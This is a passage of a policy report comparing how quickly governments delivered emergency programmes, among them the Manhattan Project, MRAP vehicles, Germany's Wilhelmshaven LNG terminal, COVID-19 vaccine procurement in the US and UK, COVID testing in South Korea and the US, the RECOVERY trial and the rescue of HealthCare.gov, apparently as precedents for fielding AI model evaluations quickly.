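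Companies normally prove a process in the laboratory and then in a small pilot plant before using it at full scale. The Manhattan Project skipped the pilot stage for much of its work, which led to shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting" during trial runs. The plutonium process had a pilot plant, but construction at Hanford started only six months after work on that plant began, too soon for the builders to learn much from it. Gosling, who wrote the Energy Department's history, says that Groves accepted the risk of abandoning traditional scientific caution because he saw no other way to have a bomb in time for the war. Production at Oak Ridge and Hanford was slow and difficult, and there was not enough material for bombs until mid-1945.

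The Manhattan Project had no normal timeline for comparison, because it was creating what the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, calls an entirely new industry. From early 1943, the project took roughly two and a half years to go from laboratory research to a delivered product, which would be a major achievement for any large organisation, according to the official history. The bombing of Hiroshima came just under three years after Groves's appointment and nearly six years after Einstein's letter. President Truman put the cost at $2 billion when he announced the bombing. Germany, whose progress had prompted the effort, surrendered in May 1945, before the first bomb was ready.

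### Mine-resistant vehicles

The US military bought Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, very quickly once it started, but it was slow to start. In February 2005 Marine Corps commanders asked urgently for armoured vehicles that could protect crews from roadside bombs. The Corps responded by adding armour to the Humvee, its standard light vehicle. Commanders kept asking for something stronger for another 18 months, and the Corps did not sign a contract for MRAPs until November 2006, when it ordered the first 144 from a single supplier. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009), testimony to Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives these dates. The first units were ready for operations in October 2007, 33 months after the request, and 21 of those months passed before the Corps signed a contract.

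The supplier delivered its first vehicles in February 2007, three months after the order. That month the Navy's acquisition chief approved a rapid programme, and the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine manufacturers because no single one could make enough. It asked them for vehicles they had already developed and kept its requirements to a minimum. Each received an order for at least four test vehicles. The Corps ended two of the contracts, one because the company couldn't deliver its test vehicles on time and the other because the vehicles didn't meet the minimum standard. This caused little delay because seven manufacturers remained.

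The Pentagon's usual policy is to finish testing a weapon before sending it to troops. GAO's *MRAP Rapid Acquisition* (2008) describes how the department instead produced, tested and fielded MRAPs, a type of mine-resistant vehicle, at the same time. Testing began in March 2007 with limited blast and driving trials to find out which designs protected their crews. Later phases used larger blasts and extended the driving to 12,000 miles per vehicle. The military ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. Ordering early was less risky because the first tests covered crew protection, which mattered most, and later ones dealt mainly with endurance and new threats.

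In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense made MRAP vehicles the department's most important purchase and gave them a DX rating, the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The department also spent money to expand steel and tyre production, and the Secretary of the Army waived a restriction on which countries could supply armour plate. The program's priority led some manufacturers to buy steel and build facilities at their own risk before they had orders. To save more time, the government fitted the radios and other equipment itself at a site in South Carolina.

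Production rose from 10 vehicles in February 2007 to a total of 6,935 by March 2008, and 9,121 had reached the military by May. For comparison, a Pentagon review panel had recommended in 2006 that no weapons programme take more than six years to reach its first operational use. Congress provided about $22.7 billion for more than 16,000 vehicles, or about $1.4 million each.

The vehicles protected their crews well, and soldiers interviewed in the field were satisfied with them overall. But they were heavy and handled badly off the road, and the department had to buy a separate all-terrain version for Afghanistan. The vehicles also needed reliability and safety fixes after production. Buying from several companies left mechanics with several unrelated designs to maintain, and in 2009 the services still didn't know what long-term upkeep would cost. Price control may have suffered too. In a Department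 of Defense inspector general's report on the Marine Corps buying command, the Pentagon's procurement director agreed with auditors that officials cannot assume a price is fair just because several companies made fixed-price offers.

Sullivan doubts that the whole approach would work elsewhere. Simple requirements and proven technology can carry over to other programmes, but a DX rating and nearly unlimited money cannot, because not every programme can be the highest priority.

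### The gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Germany looked for a replacement for the Russian pipeline gas it depended on. Ships can carry gas that has been cooled into a liquid, called liquefied natural gas (LNG), but Germany had no terminal of its own to store the liquid and warm it back into gas.

A liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal on land, with its insulated tanks and processing plant, usually takes several years to plan and build. Germany instead chartered the *Höegh Esperanza*, a ship that stores LNG and turns it back into gas on board, so only a pier, pipelines and power lines had to be built at Wilhelmshaven. Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* reports that this work took 194 days. The ship began operating there in December 2022, almost ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its capacity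 is 7.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year, according to a statement to the German parliament by Ziehm, a lawyer critical of the terminals.

The legal process moved almost as fast as the building. Parliament's LNG Acceleration Act, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), dates from 24 May, three months after the invasion. It allowed floating terminals to go ahead without an environmental impact assessment, which European law ordinarily requires before a project is approved. Deutsche Umwelthilfe and two other environmental groups complained that the Act also drastically shortened the time for the public to inspect plans and object. Deutsche Umwelthilfe says in *Widersprüche der deutschen LNG-Politik* (2026) that authorities carried out no such assessment at any of the floating terminals. The law professor Kment examined whether the exemption was compatible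 with EU law.

Unusually, construction of the pier began before its legal basis was in place, as IRS Aktuell, the magazine of a German research institute, confirms. Counting back 194 days from the pier's inauguration on 15 November gives a start in early May, before the Act existed. The state of Lower Saxony's permit for the ship and its jetty is dated 16 December, a month after the inauguration (Niedersachsen, 2022). According to IRS Aktuell, this sequence fed a suspicion that officials had settled the outcome before the procedure ended, or even before it began. Environmental groups filed numerous objections, which the authorities rejected.

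Most of the objections concerned chlorine. The ship treats the seawater it uses with chlorine to stop organisms growing in its pipes, then discharges the water near the Wadden Sea, a protected tidal area. Australian authorities had earlier refused to let the same ship operate at its intended site there because of these discharges, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *LNG-Standort Wilhelmshaven* (2026). An environmental association sued over the discharge permit, and in December 2024 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case. The court held that other ways to keep the pipes clean were not yet state of the art (judgment reproduced in Omnilex, 2024). The ruling settled that the permit was lawful but did not replace the assessment of the whole project that Germany had skipped.

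Whether Germany needed so much capacity is also disputed. Ziehm cites a March 2023 report in which the government planned for clear overcapacity and added a 10 per cent risk margin to forecast demand. A government that has just lost its main gas supplier has good reason to plan for spare capacity, though that reason weakens as the crisis recedes. The state-owned operator, Deutsche Energy Terminal, credits the Wilhelmshaven terminal, which has since received its hundredth LNG delivery, with securing supplies during the crisis. In November 2022 the economy ministry put the cost of the government's floating terminals, including Wilhelmshaven, at about €6.5 billion, more than double its first budget.

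As amended in 2023, the Act set most of its accelerated rules to expire on 30 June 2025, but the Wilhelmshaven permit lets the terminal handle LNG until the end of 2043.

### The four programmes in figures

| | Liberty ships | Manhattan Project | MRAP vehicles | Wilhelmshaven terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Sinking of British merchant ships, 1939–40 | Fear of a German atomic bomb, 1939 | Roadside bombs; urgent request in February 2005 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 |
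| **Normal timeline** | 15 months to a first standard cargo ship | None, as the industry was new | Up to six years, on a review panel's proposed limit | Several years for a terminal on land |
| **Achieved timeline** | 12 months from announcement to first ship; building time then fell from 236 days to 42 | Just under 3 years from Groves's appointment; nearly 6 from Einstein's letter | 33 months from request to first units ready; 8 months from programme approval | 194 days of construction; almost 10 months from the invasion |
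| **Cost** | $1.5–2.1 million a ship (Bourneuf); $2.7–3.8 million at Calship (Thompson) | $2 billion | $22.7 billion for over 16,000 vehicles | About €6.5 billion for all the government's floating terminals |
| **Procedure changed** | One borrowed design for all yards; sections welded away from the slipway | Several routes at once; pilot stage cut short or dropped; AAA rating | Existing designs from several makers; testing alongside delivery; DX rating | No environmental impact assessment; shorter objection periods; chartered ship |
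| **What was sacrificed** | Speed at sea and weld quality; over a tenth of the fleet fractured | Money spent on parallel plants; reliable early production | Off-road mobility, reliability and simple maintenance | Environmental review and public participation |

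## How did governments get COVID-19 vaccines in under a year?

In early 2020 nobody had ever made a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus, so governments could not order more of a proven design, as the Pentagon had done with armoured vehicles. By mid-December, Britain and the United States had authorised a vaccine and begun vaccinations. A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement* by Baroness Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. Governments saved some of that time by paying companies to carry out steps simultaneously that they normally do one after another. Research done before the pandemic also saved some.

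### Why a vaccine normally takes ten years

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the usual sequence for developing a vaccine. Researchers choose a target, the piece of the virus that the immune system should learn to recognise, then design a candidate vaccine and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow, in three phases. Phase 1 usually tests the vaccine in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, to look for side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests it in dozens to hundreds of people, to get a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 tests it in hundreds to thousands, including people at higher risk of infection. The regulator decides on a licence only after all three phases.

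Much of the waiting in normal vaccine development is deliberate. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they complete phases in sequence partly to limit their losses, because each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and its results help them judge whether the next will succeed. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3.

Buyers also wait. In Britain, the health authorities normally buy a vaccine after the regulator approves it, then companies make it in quantity and the health service works out how to deliver it. Companies do make some vaccine earlier, since regulators inspect the production process too, but few would pay for hundreds of millions of doses of a vaccine that might fail in phase 3. This caution makes sense for a company spending its own money, but in a pandemic the harm from each month's delay falls on everyone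 else.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments, on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The health department had already made awards to three companies in March and April, including $430 million to Moderna, and the first clinical trials had started by the end of March.

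Officials set three conditions for a candidate. It needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting phase 3 between July and November, and a production method that could yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They backed six candidates using three technologies:

- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions, wrapped in a particle of fat, from which the body's own cells make a viral protein.
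- Viral vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless altered virus.
- Protein vaccines contain the viral protein itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

No licensed vaccine had used either of the first two, but companies could in theory adapt them quickly. The third was slower but had a long record, for example in hepatitis B vaccines. Using three technologies protected the programme if one turned out to be unsafe or too hard to manufacture. It offered much less protection against an error common to all six vaccines, which trained the immune system on the same target, the spike protein on the virus's surface.

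All six companies kept the order of the early safety steps, testing their vaccines on a small number of people before moving to large trials. They saved time by shortening the gaps between stages. One company spent three weeks on its phase 2 data instead of its usual six months, and every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. At least half began phase 1 without finishing certain animal studies, which they ran alongside the trials or replaced with data from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company also skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might give people more than they needed, a drawback when doses are scarce.

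The US government paid for large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Between March and November 2020 it made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion for developing, making or buying an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Each of the six production awards covered 100 million doses.

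| Company | Technology | Award | Value | When the government paid | US authorisation by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | At milestones along the way | None |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | At milestones along the way | None; phase 3 not yet begun |
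| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones along the way | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020 | $1 billion | At milestones along the way | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | At milestones along the way | None |

Pfizer, the first company to succeed, took no federal money for development. It carried that risk itself and had a guaranteed buyer if the vaccine worked, so its success is weak evidence that Washington's development funding was essential. By contrast, the government paid for Moderna's trials and gave it cash as it met each milestone, which officials said helped the company with cash flow. Pfizer charged $19.50 a dose and Moderna $12.25, but Moderna's development award and a $3 bonus for early authorisation made its first 100 million doses at least as expensive. The contracts differed mainly in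 who would lose the money if the vaccine failed. The other five companies also let officials into their factories, which Pfizer did not have to do.

Money didn't solve every shortage. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had normally shipped within a week. By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 of the vaccine makers' supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. Officials sped up visas for the foreign technicians who install and certify equipment, and asked the Defense Department to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants with unfilled posts. That is a small number for a programme of this size, but a shortage of inspectors can hold up a production line. Quality problems still occurred at Emergent BioSolutions, which made vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca and later ruined millions of doses.

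The last step used an existing legal power. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow the temporary use of an unlicensed vaccine. The law requires a reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA asked for more, including clear and compelling evidence from at least one phase 3 trial. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, 210 days after the launch of Warp Speed, and Moderna's a week later. Both had shown about 95 per cent efficacy. The FDA had a median of two months of follow-up on the volunteers, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. The trials continued after the authorisations.

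### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain launched its Vaccine Taskforce inside the business department in April 2020. The taskforce planned for about 30 million people at high risk, which gave Britain far less buying power than the United States or the European Union. Kate Bingham recalls in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) that the first staff were a few civil servants who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry. They had asked a management consultancy with no specialist expertise in vaccines to survey the world's vaccine candidates.

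Bingham, a biotechnology investor, was already advising the team when the health secretary asked her on 5 May to chair it. She accepted the next day, on conditions that included a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She took the survey back from the consultants and gave it to people from industry. She argued in oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that governments that outsource such work never build the capability themselves.

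Eleven people ran the Taskforce, meeting three mornings a week. By December it had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, about 40 per cent of them from outside the civil service, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

About 190 vaccines were in development worldwide in April 2020. The Taskforce dropped those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It then cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver. It began detailed checks on 12, opened negotiations with six companies and had signed five contracts by 8 December.

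Buying several vaccines made sense because any one of them was likely to fail. Experts told Bingham in April that a candidate already in clinical trials had about a 15 per cent chance of working, and an earlier-stage one 10 per cent or less. If each candidate had a 15 per cent chance and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of *n* candidates worked would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 56 per cent for five vaccines and 86 per cent for the 12 that the Taskforce first planned to buy. The true odds were probably lower, since vaccines that share a target can fail for the same reason. The business department's estimate in June, which also covered on-time delivery, was between 26 and 77 per cent.

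The five contracts covered 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The government agreed to pay £914 million of that before any regulator had approved a vaccine, and only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed. The department estimated the economic benefit of the whole effort at between £11 billion and £231 billion, excluding wider health and social benefits. Bingham thought such estimates were guesswork, and given the width of the range, she was probably right. But even on the lowest figure, the upfront payments were worth making if they raised the chance of a timely vaccine by about eight percentage points.

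The UK Vaccine Taskforce also chose vaccines by delivery date. According to its own review of 2020, it put Pfizer ahead of Moderna because Moderna was likely to deliver up to four months later. Britain ordered 40 million doses from Pfizer in October and only 7 million from Moderna in November.

Bingham's line to the prime minister was probably valuable for the backing it implied, since she says she had little contact with him and spoke to the business secretary most weeks. The changes to spending approval are easier to measure. The department's investment committee reviewed the Taskforce's proposals in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks, and a single panel of four ministers then decided on the largest purchases, so departments did not have to approve them one after another. The Taskforce still had to write full business cases, often over 100 pages long, on a standard form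 that had no section for the science. The Treasury did not approve the overall budget until September. Bingham calls that too slow but says it did no harm, because the Taskforce could negotiate in the meantime.

Ministers gave up some ordinary safeguards. Bingham became chair of the Taskforce without an open competition while married to a Treasury minister, though she describes the check on her conflicts of interest as thorough. The Taskforce did not score candidate vaccines on a common scale, which the National Audit Office said made the choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers were deciding as information arrived and could not compare the vaccines side by side. Four of the five contracts put no limit on what taxpayers might owe if people harmed by a vaccine sued its maker.

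Construction was harder to speed up than purchasing. The UK government spent £93 million to bring forward the opening of a national vaccine manufacturing centre from summer 2022 to summer 2021. By August 2020, the expected date for full operation had slipped to early 2022, two or three months earlier than originally planned.

Britain's regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine for temporary supply on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA, and vaccinations began on 8 December. The vaccine programme had cost £5.6 billion by the end of October 2021, including £2.9 billion for vaccines, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*.

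### What scientists had done before 2020

Both governments could build on earlier research. Outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS in 2002–3 and MERS in 2012, had led scientists to work on vaccines against coronaviruses, which use the spike protein to enter human cells. None of those vaccines succeeded, but they gave researchers designs to modify in 2020.

The technologies were older still. Researchers had spent decades on mRNA, and Hallett notes that they had conceived many of the early mRNA vaccines as cancer treatments. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology, about 2 per cent of the value of the company's 2020 production contract. GAO had no information on what the grant achieved, so its report can't show that the grant sped up the later work. There is better evidence that the technologies themselves helped. All six Warp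 Speed companies said earlier experience with their technologies supported steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. One had already done more than ten animal safety studies. Janssen reused the altered virus from its Ebola vaccine.

Trial methods and networks were also in place. Researchers had used overlapping trials to test a vaccine during the Ebola epidemic in Africa. Britain had a publicly funded clinical research body, whose head of business development joined the Taskforce to organise its trials. British manufacturers and universities began working together on production in February 2020, two months before the Taskforce existed.

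Governments had prepared much less. Bingham found no British plan for a vaccine against an unknown disease, and thought the health department's plans leaned too heavily on influenza. Officials could set up the buying organisation in weeks only because companies and universities already had vaccine technology to offer. If the virus had appeared before anyone had worked on mRNA or viral vectors, developers could still have used older methods, but Bingham describes these as slower to develop at scale. It is impossible to say how much of the usual decade of development the emergency measures saved on their own. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat, depends on that kind of research being done beforehand.

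### The slow start to vaccination

American vaccinations began on 14 December 2020 but were far short of the federal target by the end of the month. GAO said in January that the early rollout "did not match expectations". Production was also behind, with companies having released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million Warp Speed had aimed to produce. The supply shortage does not explain, however, why local officials were unprepared for the doses they did receive.

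The federal government decided how many doses to send to each of 64 states, territories and large cities, which then approved orders from hospitals, pharmacies and clinics. State and local health bodies told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. Clinics can't schedule patients or staff without that information. The federal advisory committee on vaccines did not recommend who should be vaccinated first until December, and each state could set a different order. In September, three months before the first injection, GAO had recommended a documented national plan for distribution.

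Britain had a similar weakness and corrected more of it in time. Public Health England, the agency that handled vaccine storage and transport, complained after June that the Taskforce's senior groups had no one with experience of delivering vaccines. By August three health bodies had each set up a board to plan the rollout. In September the health secretary put one official in charge, and from then on the delivery side regularly attended the Taskforce's meetings. The health service could also build on 17 vaccination programmes, and the Taskforce's early contracts gave it time to plan. But it had to prepare for several vaccines with different storage needs. Pfizer's had to stay between −80°C and −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses.

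The English programme had vaccinated two-thirds of adults by 19 July 2021, in line with its targets, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. By the end of October, 86 per cent of White British adults had received two doses, compared with 48 per cent of adults of Chinese origin, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022).

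The United States sped up too. By 27 March 2021, health workers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses the government had distributed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a distribution strategy that month, but it only outlined the agency's activities and left the details to later reports.

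## How fast have governments fielded expert teams, tests and trials?

Evaluating an AI model requires skilled people, access to the model and permission to test it, but little construction. The closest precedents are therefore emergencies in which skilled people, access and permission were scarce. In early 2020, South Korea and the United States needed many laboratories to start testing for COVID-19, and Britain started a drug trial in its hospitals. In the autumn of 2013, the US government had about two months to repair a website through which millions of people were supposed to buy health insurance.

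### COVID-19 testing in South Korea

South Korea and the United States each confirmed a first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and each issued its first emergency approval for a test on 4 February. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. The United States has more than six times as many people, so South Korea had tested roughly 30 times as large a share of its population.

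South Korea was ready in 2020 largely because it had handled an earlier outbreak badly. In 2015, 186 people there caught MERS, more than anywhere else outside the Middle East. The national disease agency did all the testing itself until 30 May, when the virus was already spreading inside hospitals, and private laboratories joined only in June. No MERS test had official approval, so hospitals used tests sold for research only, and officials lost time working out which were accurate. This account comes from *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025). All three work for the disease agency and have an interest in presenting its later response well, but they are frank about 2015.

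After MERS, South Korea's government created an emergency procedure for approving unlicensed tests, a standing body for officials to consult private experts, and a national system for accrediting laboratories. It also raised its budget for infectious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in 2016 and put about half of that into research and development, according to Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*.

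South Korea approved its first COVID-19 test kit eight days after asking companies for one. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting in Seoul during the Lunar New Year holiday. They asked for a test immediately and promised quick approval. The disease agency opened applications the next day, and on 29 January it published its own testing method as a reference for companies. Officials first reviewed each company's documents. The agency and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine then compared the kit with the agency's method, and only kits that performed at least as well could go forward for approval. Kogene Biotech received the first approval on 4 February.

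The agency recruited hospitals and other medical institutions to run the tests while it was still checking the kits. Each had to complete training and pass a proficiency test. On 7 February, 47 of them began testing, and national capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Another 31 joined around 20 February, when officials began testing about 9,000 members of a church at the centre of an outbreak in Daegu.

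It took ten days to get from the call for applications to working laboratories. When South Korea first used the new procedure, for the Zika virus in 2016, the same steps took about 60 days. Both tests rely on PCR, a technique that copies a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, so officials could reuse the detailed procedures from 2016. Park and colleagues think the process could take longer for a completely new pathogen or a test that depends on imported supplies.

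Officials improvised the station meeting and the decision to enlist private laboratories when there were only four known cases. They also risked lower-quality tests. Lee Hyukmin of the laboratory society, who was at the meeting, told Reuters that a kit approved in a week isn't as good as one that has been through a year of clinical trials. In the early days the government therefore checked whether laboratories' results matched its own on an initial pool of patient samples.

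### The faulty American test kit

In the United States, the FDA authorised a test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) one day after receiving the complete application, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. The FDA expected the CDC's kit to meet the country's early needs because the CDC is often the first American body to get samples of a new pathogen, which developers need to show that a test works. The federal government had no plan for what to do if the kit failed.

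The CDC made its COVID-19 test kit available to 115 laboratories. By 10 February 2020, ten public health laboratories had reported problems with one of its components, and two days later the total was 26. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes the laboratory that led the work as a research group of two or three scientists with a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year and no procedures for developing or manufacturing test kits. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people on 15 January and got about 13, some part-time. The team used four versions of the quality-control procedures and shipped kits before it had finished checking them.

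Another CDC laboratory, short of space, made both the kit's chemicals and the synthetic viral material for checking them, although it normally kept these tasks apart to avoid contamination. An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories in February concluded that the design was sound and that contamination had caused the fault. The CDC's later investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

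Contamination alone need not have delayed testing across the United States. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that European laboratories also received contaminated supplies, which delayed testing in several countries, but 38 laboratories in 24 countries could already test by 29 January. American laboratories had fewer alternatives because of the rules. In normal times, hospital and university laboratories faced less scrutiny when they used tests they had developed themselves. The emergency declaration at the end of January required FDA authorisation for such tests, although it made vaccines and drugs easier to develop.

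Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces this to the origins of the two approval systems. Congress created the American one after the 2001 anthrax attacks, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people exposed in an attack, whereas South Korea designed its own for detecting disease. Kim also notes that South Korea authorised new COVID-19 vaccines much more slowly than the United States. In both countries, emergency approval worked best for the kind of product it was designed for.

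The FDA was also slow to see the problem because it normally deals with companies and agencies that develop tests, not with the laboratories that use them. It had assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC kit. On 21 February, after seeing press reports, it asked the CDC and learned that only seven were. Three days later, the association of public health laboratories asked permission for its members to use their own tests. Some laboratories had not known that they could apply for authorisation.

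On 26 February the FDA let laboratories drop the component that had caused the most trouble. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories use their own tests once they had validated them and notified the agency, and gave them 15 working days to submit a full application. Fortune (2020) reported that 31 public health laboratories could test by that evening, compared with 12 until the previous week. Neither change required new science, and the FDA could have made the second one weeks earlier, although laboratories would still have struggled to get virus samples for validation.

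| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First case | First case |
| 27–31 January | Officials meet companies, open applications and publish a test method | Health department declares an emergency |
| 4 February | Approval of a private company's test | Approval of the CDC's kit |
| 7–12 February | 47 institutions start testing; second company wins approval | 26 laboratories report a faulty component |
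| 20–21 February | 31 more institutions join | Seven public laboratories are using the kit |
| 27–29 February | Two more companies win approval | FDA lets laboratories use their own tests before review |
| Mid-March | More than 290,000 people tested | About 60,000 tests run |

Once manufacturers outside the CDC took over production, test kits were no longer the main shortage. The manufacturers had released more than five million tests by the second week of March, far more than laboratories had run. Some laboratories were short of other supplies and trained staff.

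Relaxing the rules also caused problems. On 16 March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease, without seeking authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under that policy, and some were so poor that the agency acted against them. From 4 May it required manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten working days of notifying it. South Korea avoided much of this by shortening the review while still comparing tests with a reference method.

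### The RECOVERY trial

In March 2020, doctors had to choose treatments for COVID-19 without good evidence. Many gave patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, based on weak laboratory experiments. A randomised trial can show whether a treatment works because it assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford coordinated, initially compared usual hospital care with usual care plus one of four existing drugs: hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin, the HIV treatment lopinavir–ritonavir, or dexamethasone, a steroid already used for inflammatory diseases.

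*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that the trial recruited its first patients on 19 March, nine days after the investigators submitted its protocol, the plan for running it. The drug regulator and a research ethics committee still had to approve the trial before it could start.

RECOVERY's investigators borrowed much of the trial's design from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart-attack treatments that kept the work of enrolling each patient to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that front-line hospitals had little capacity for research in 2020, so the investigators made RECOVERY's rules equally simple. Patients could join if doctors knew or suspected that they had COVID-19 and judged the treatments suitable. Doctors and patients knew which drug the patient was getting, which made the trial quicker to start than one with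 dummy pills but could have influenced other aspects of care.

The investigators could drop a drug that failed and add another without starting a new trial. An independent committee reviewed interim results and would release them if there was strong evidence on deaths. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* records that azithromycin replaced interferon beta on the list of drugs in the early drafts.

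RECOVERY eventually ran in 176 hospitals, which already belonged to one national health service. A publicly funded clinical research network supported the trial. The investigators used a data platform that combined patient records from across the service, which made it quicker to find patients and analyse results. By 8 June, 11,303 patients had joined, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. The investigators announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined and 98 days after they submitted the protocol.

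That comparison covered 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone and 4,321 who received usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7 per cent of the others, a difference of about one death for every 36 patients treated. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* reports that the risk of death fell by 36 per cent among patients on ventilators and by 18 per cent among those receiving oxygen only. Patients who needed neither got no clear benefit, and the drug may have harmed them.

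A trial had to be large to detect this. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would typically move the gap between the two death rates by about 1.1 percentage points (the standard error), so a gap of 2.8 points stands out. In a trial a tenth of the size, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, larger than the effect. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths. Those results do not contradict RECOVERY's, because small trials would often miss an effect of this size. But a later analysis that pooled the trials relied heavily on RECOVERY, so much of the evidence comes from one trial without a placebo group.

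The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir did not work. The World Health Organization recommended steroids for severe cases in September 2020, partly because of the dexamethasone result.

Most of what made RECOVERY fast existed before the pandemic, including the hospitals' common organisation, the research network, the trial design and the drugs. The investigators improvised in choosing which drugs to test and wrote the protocol for the new disease. A country with separate hospital systems could have copied the protocol in a day but would still have needed to get its hospitals to work together. Laboratories in the United States could test and were asking to, but for most of February many lacked either a working kit or permission to use their own tests.

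### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

The US government built HealthCare.gov so that people in states without their own insurance marketplace could buy health insurance under the 2010 Affordable Care Act. When the site opened on 1 October 2013, about 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as planned for. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General's case study (2017) draws on interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors.

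The system for creating accounts failed first. Every visitor had to pass through it, but QSSI, the contractor that built it, had made it too small because it believed people could browse plans without an account. The jam also kept programmers out, so they could not see how many faults there were in the main software, which a second contractor, CGI Federal, had written. The parts had arrived too late for anyone to test the whole site from end to end. Each contractor monitored only its own system, so no team could see all of them. A member of the repair team later recalled that CNN was often the quickest way to find out whether the site was working.

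The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had tried to add resources before the launch. In late September it asked its hosting company to double the site's computing capacity in 72 hours. The company rented planes to fly in equipment and more than doubled the capacity, but the software still failed. By then staff from several government and contractor offices had also joined the work, but those who knew nothing about the programme could not contribute quickly. At various times since 2011, people in and around the agency had suggested hiring a systems integrator, a contractor that coordinates the others.

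The health department announced new leadership for the repair on 22 October, three weeks after the launch. It put a well-known federal manager in charge, and an official with business operations experience ran the daily work and reported to the White House. The government's chief technology officer recruited a small team of engineers and managers from leading technology companies. CMS hired QSSI, the contractor whose own system had failed first, as systems integrator, which by all accounts improved coordination.

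The new leaders made several choices that saved time:

- They repaired the existing software, because rebuilding it would have taken too long and the original programmers were willing to help.
- They moved the separate command centres into one site in Columbia, Maryland, where policy staff could tell programmers what the site was supposed to do.
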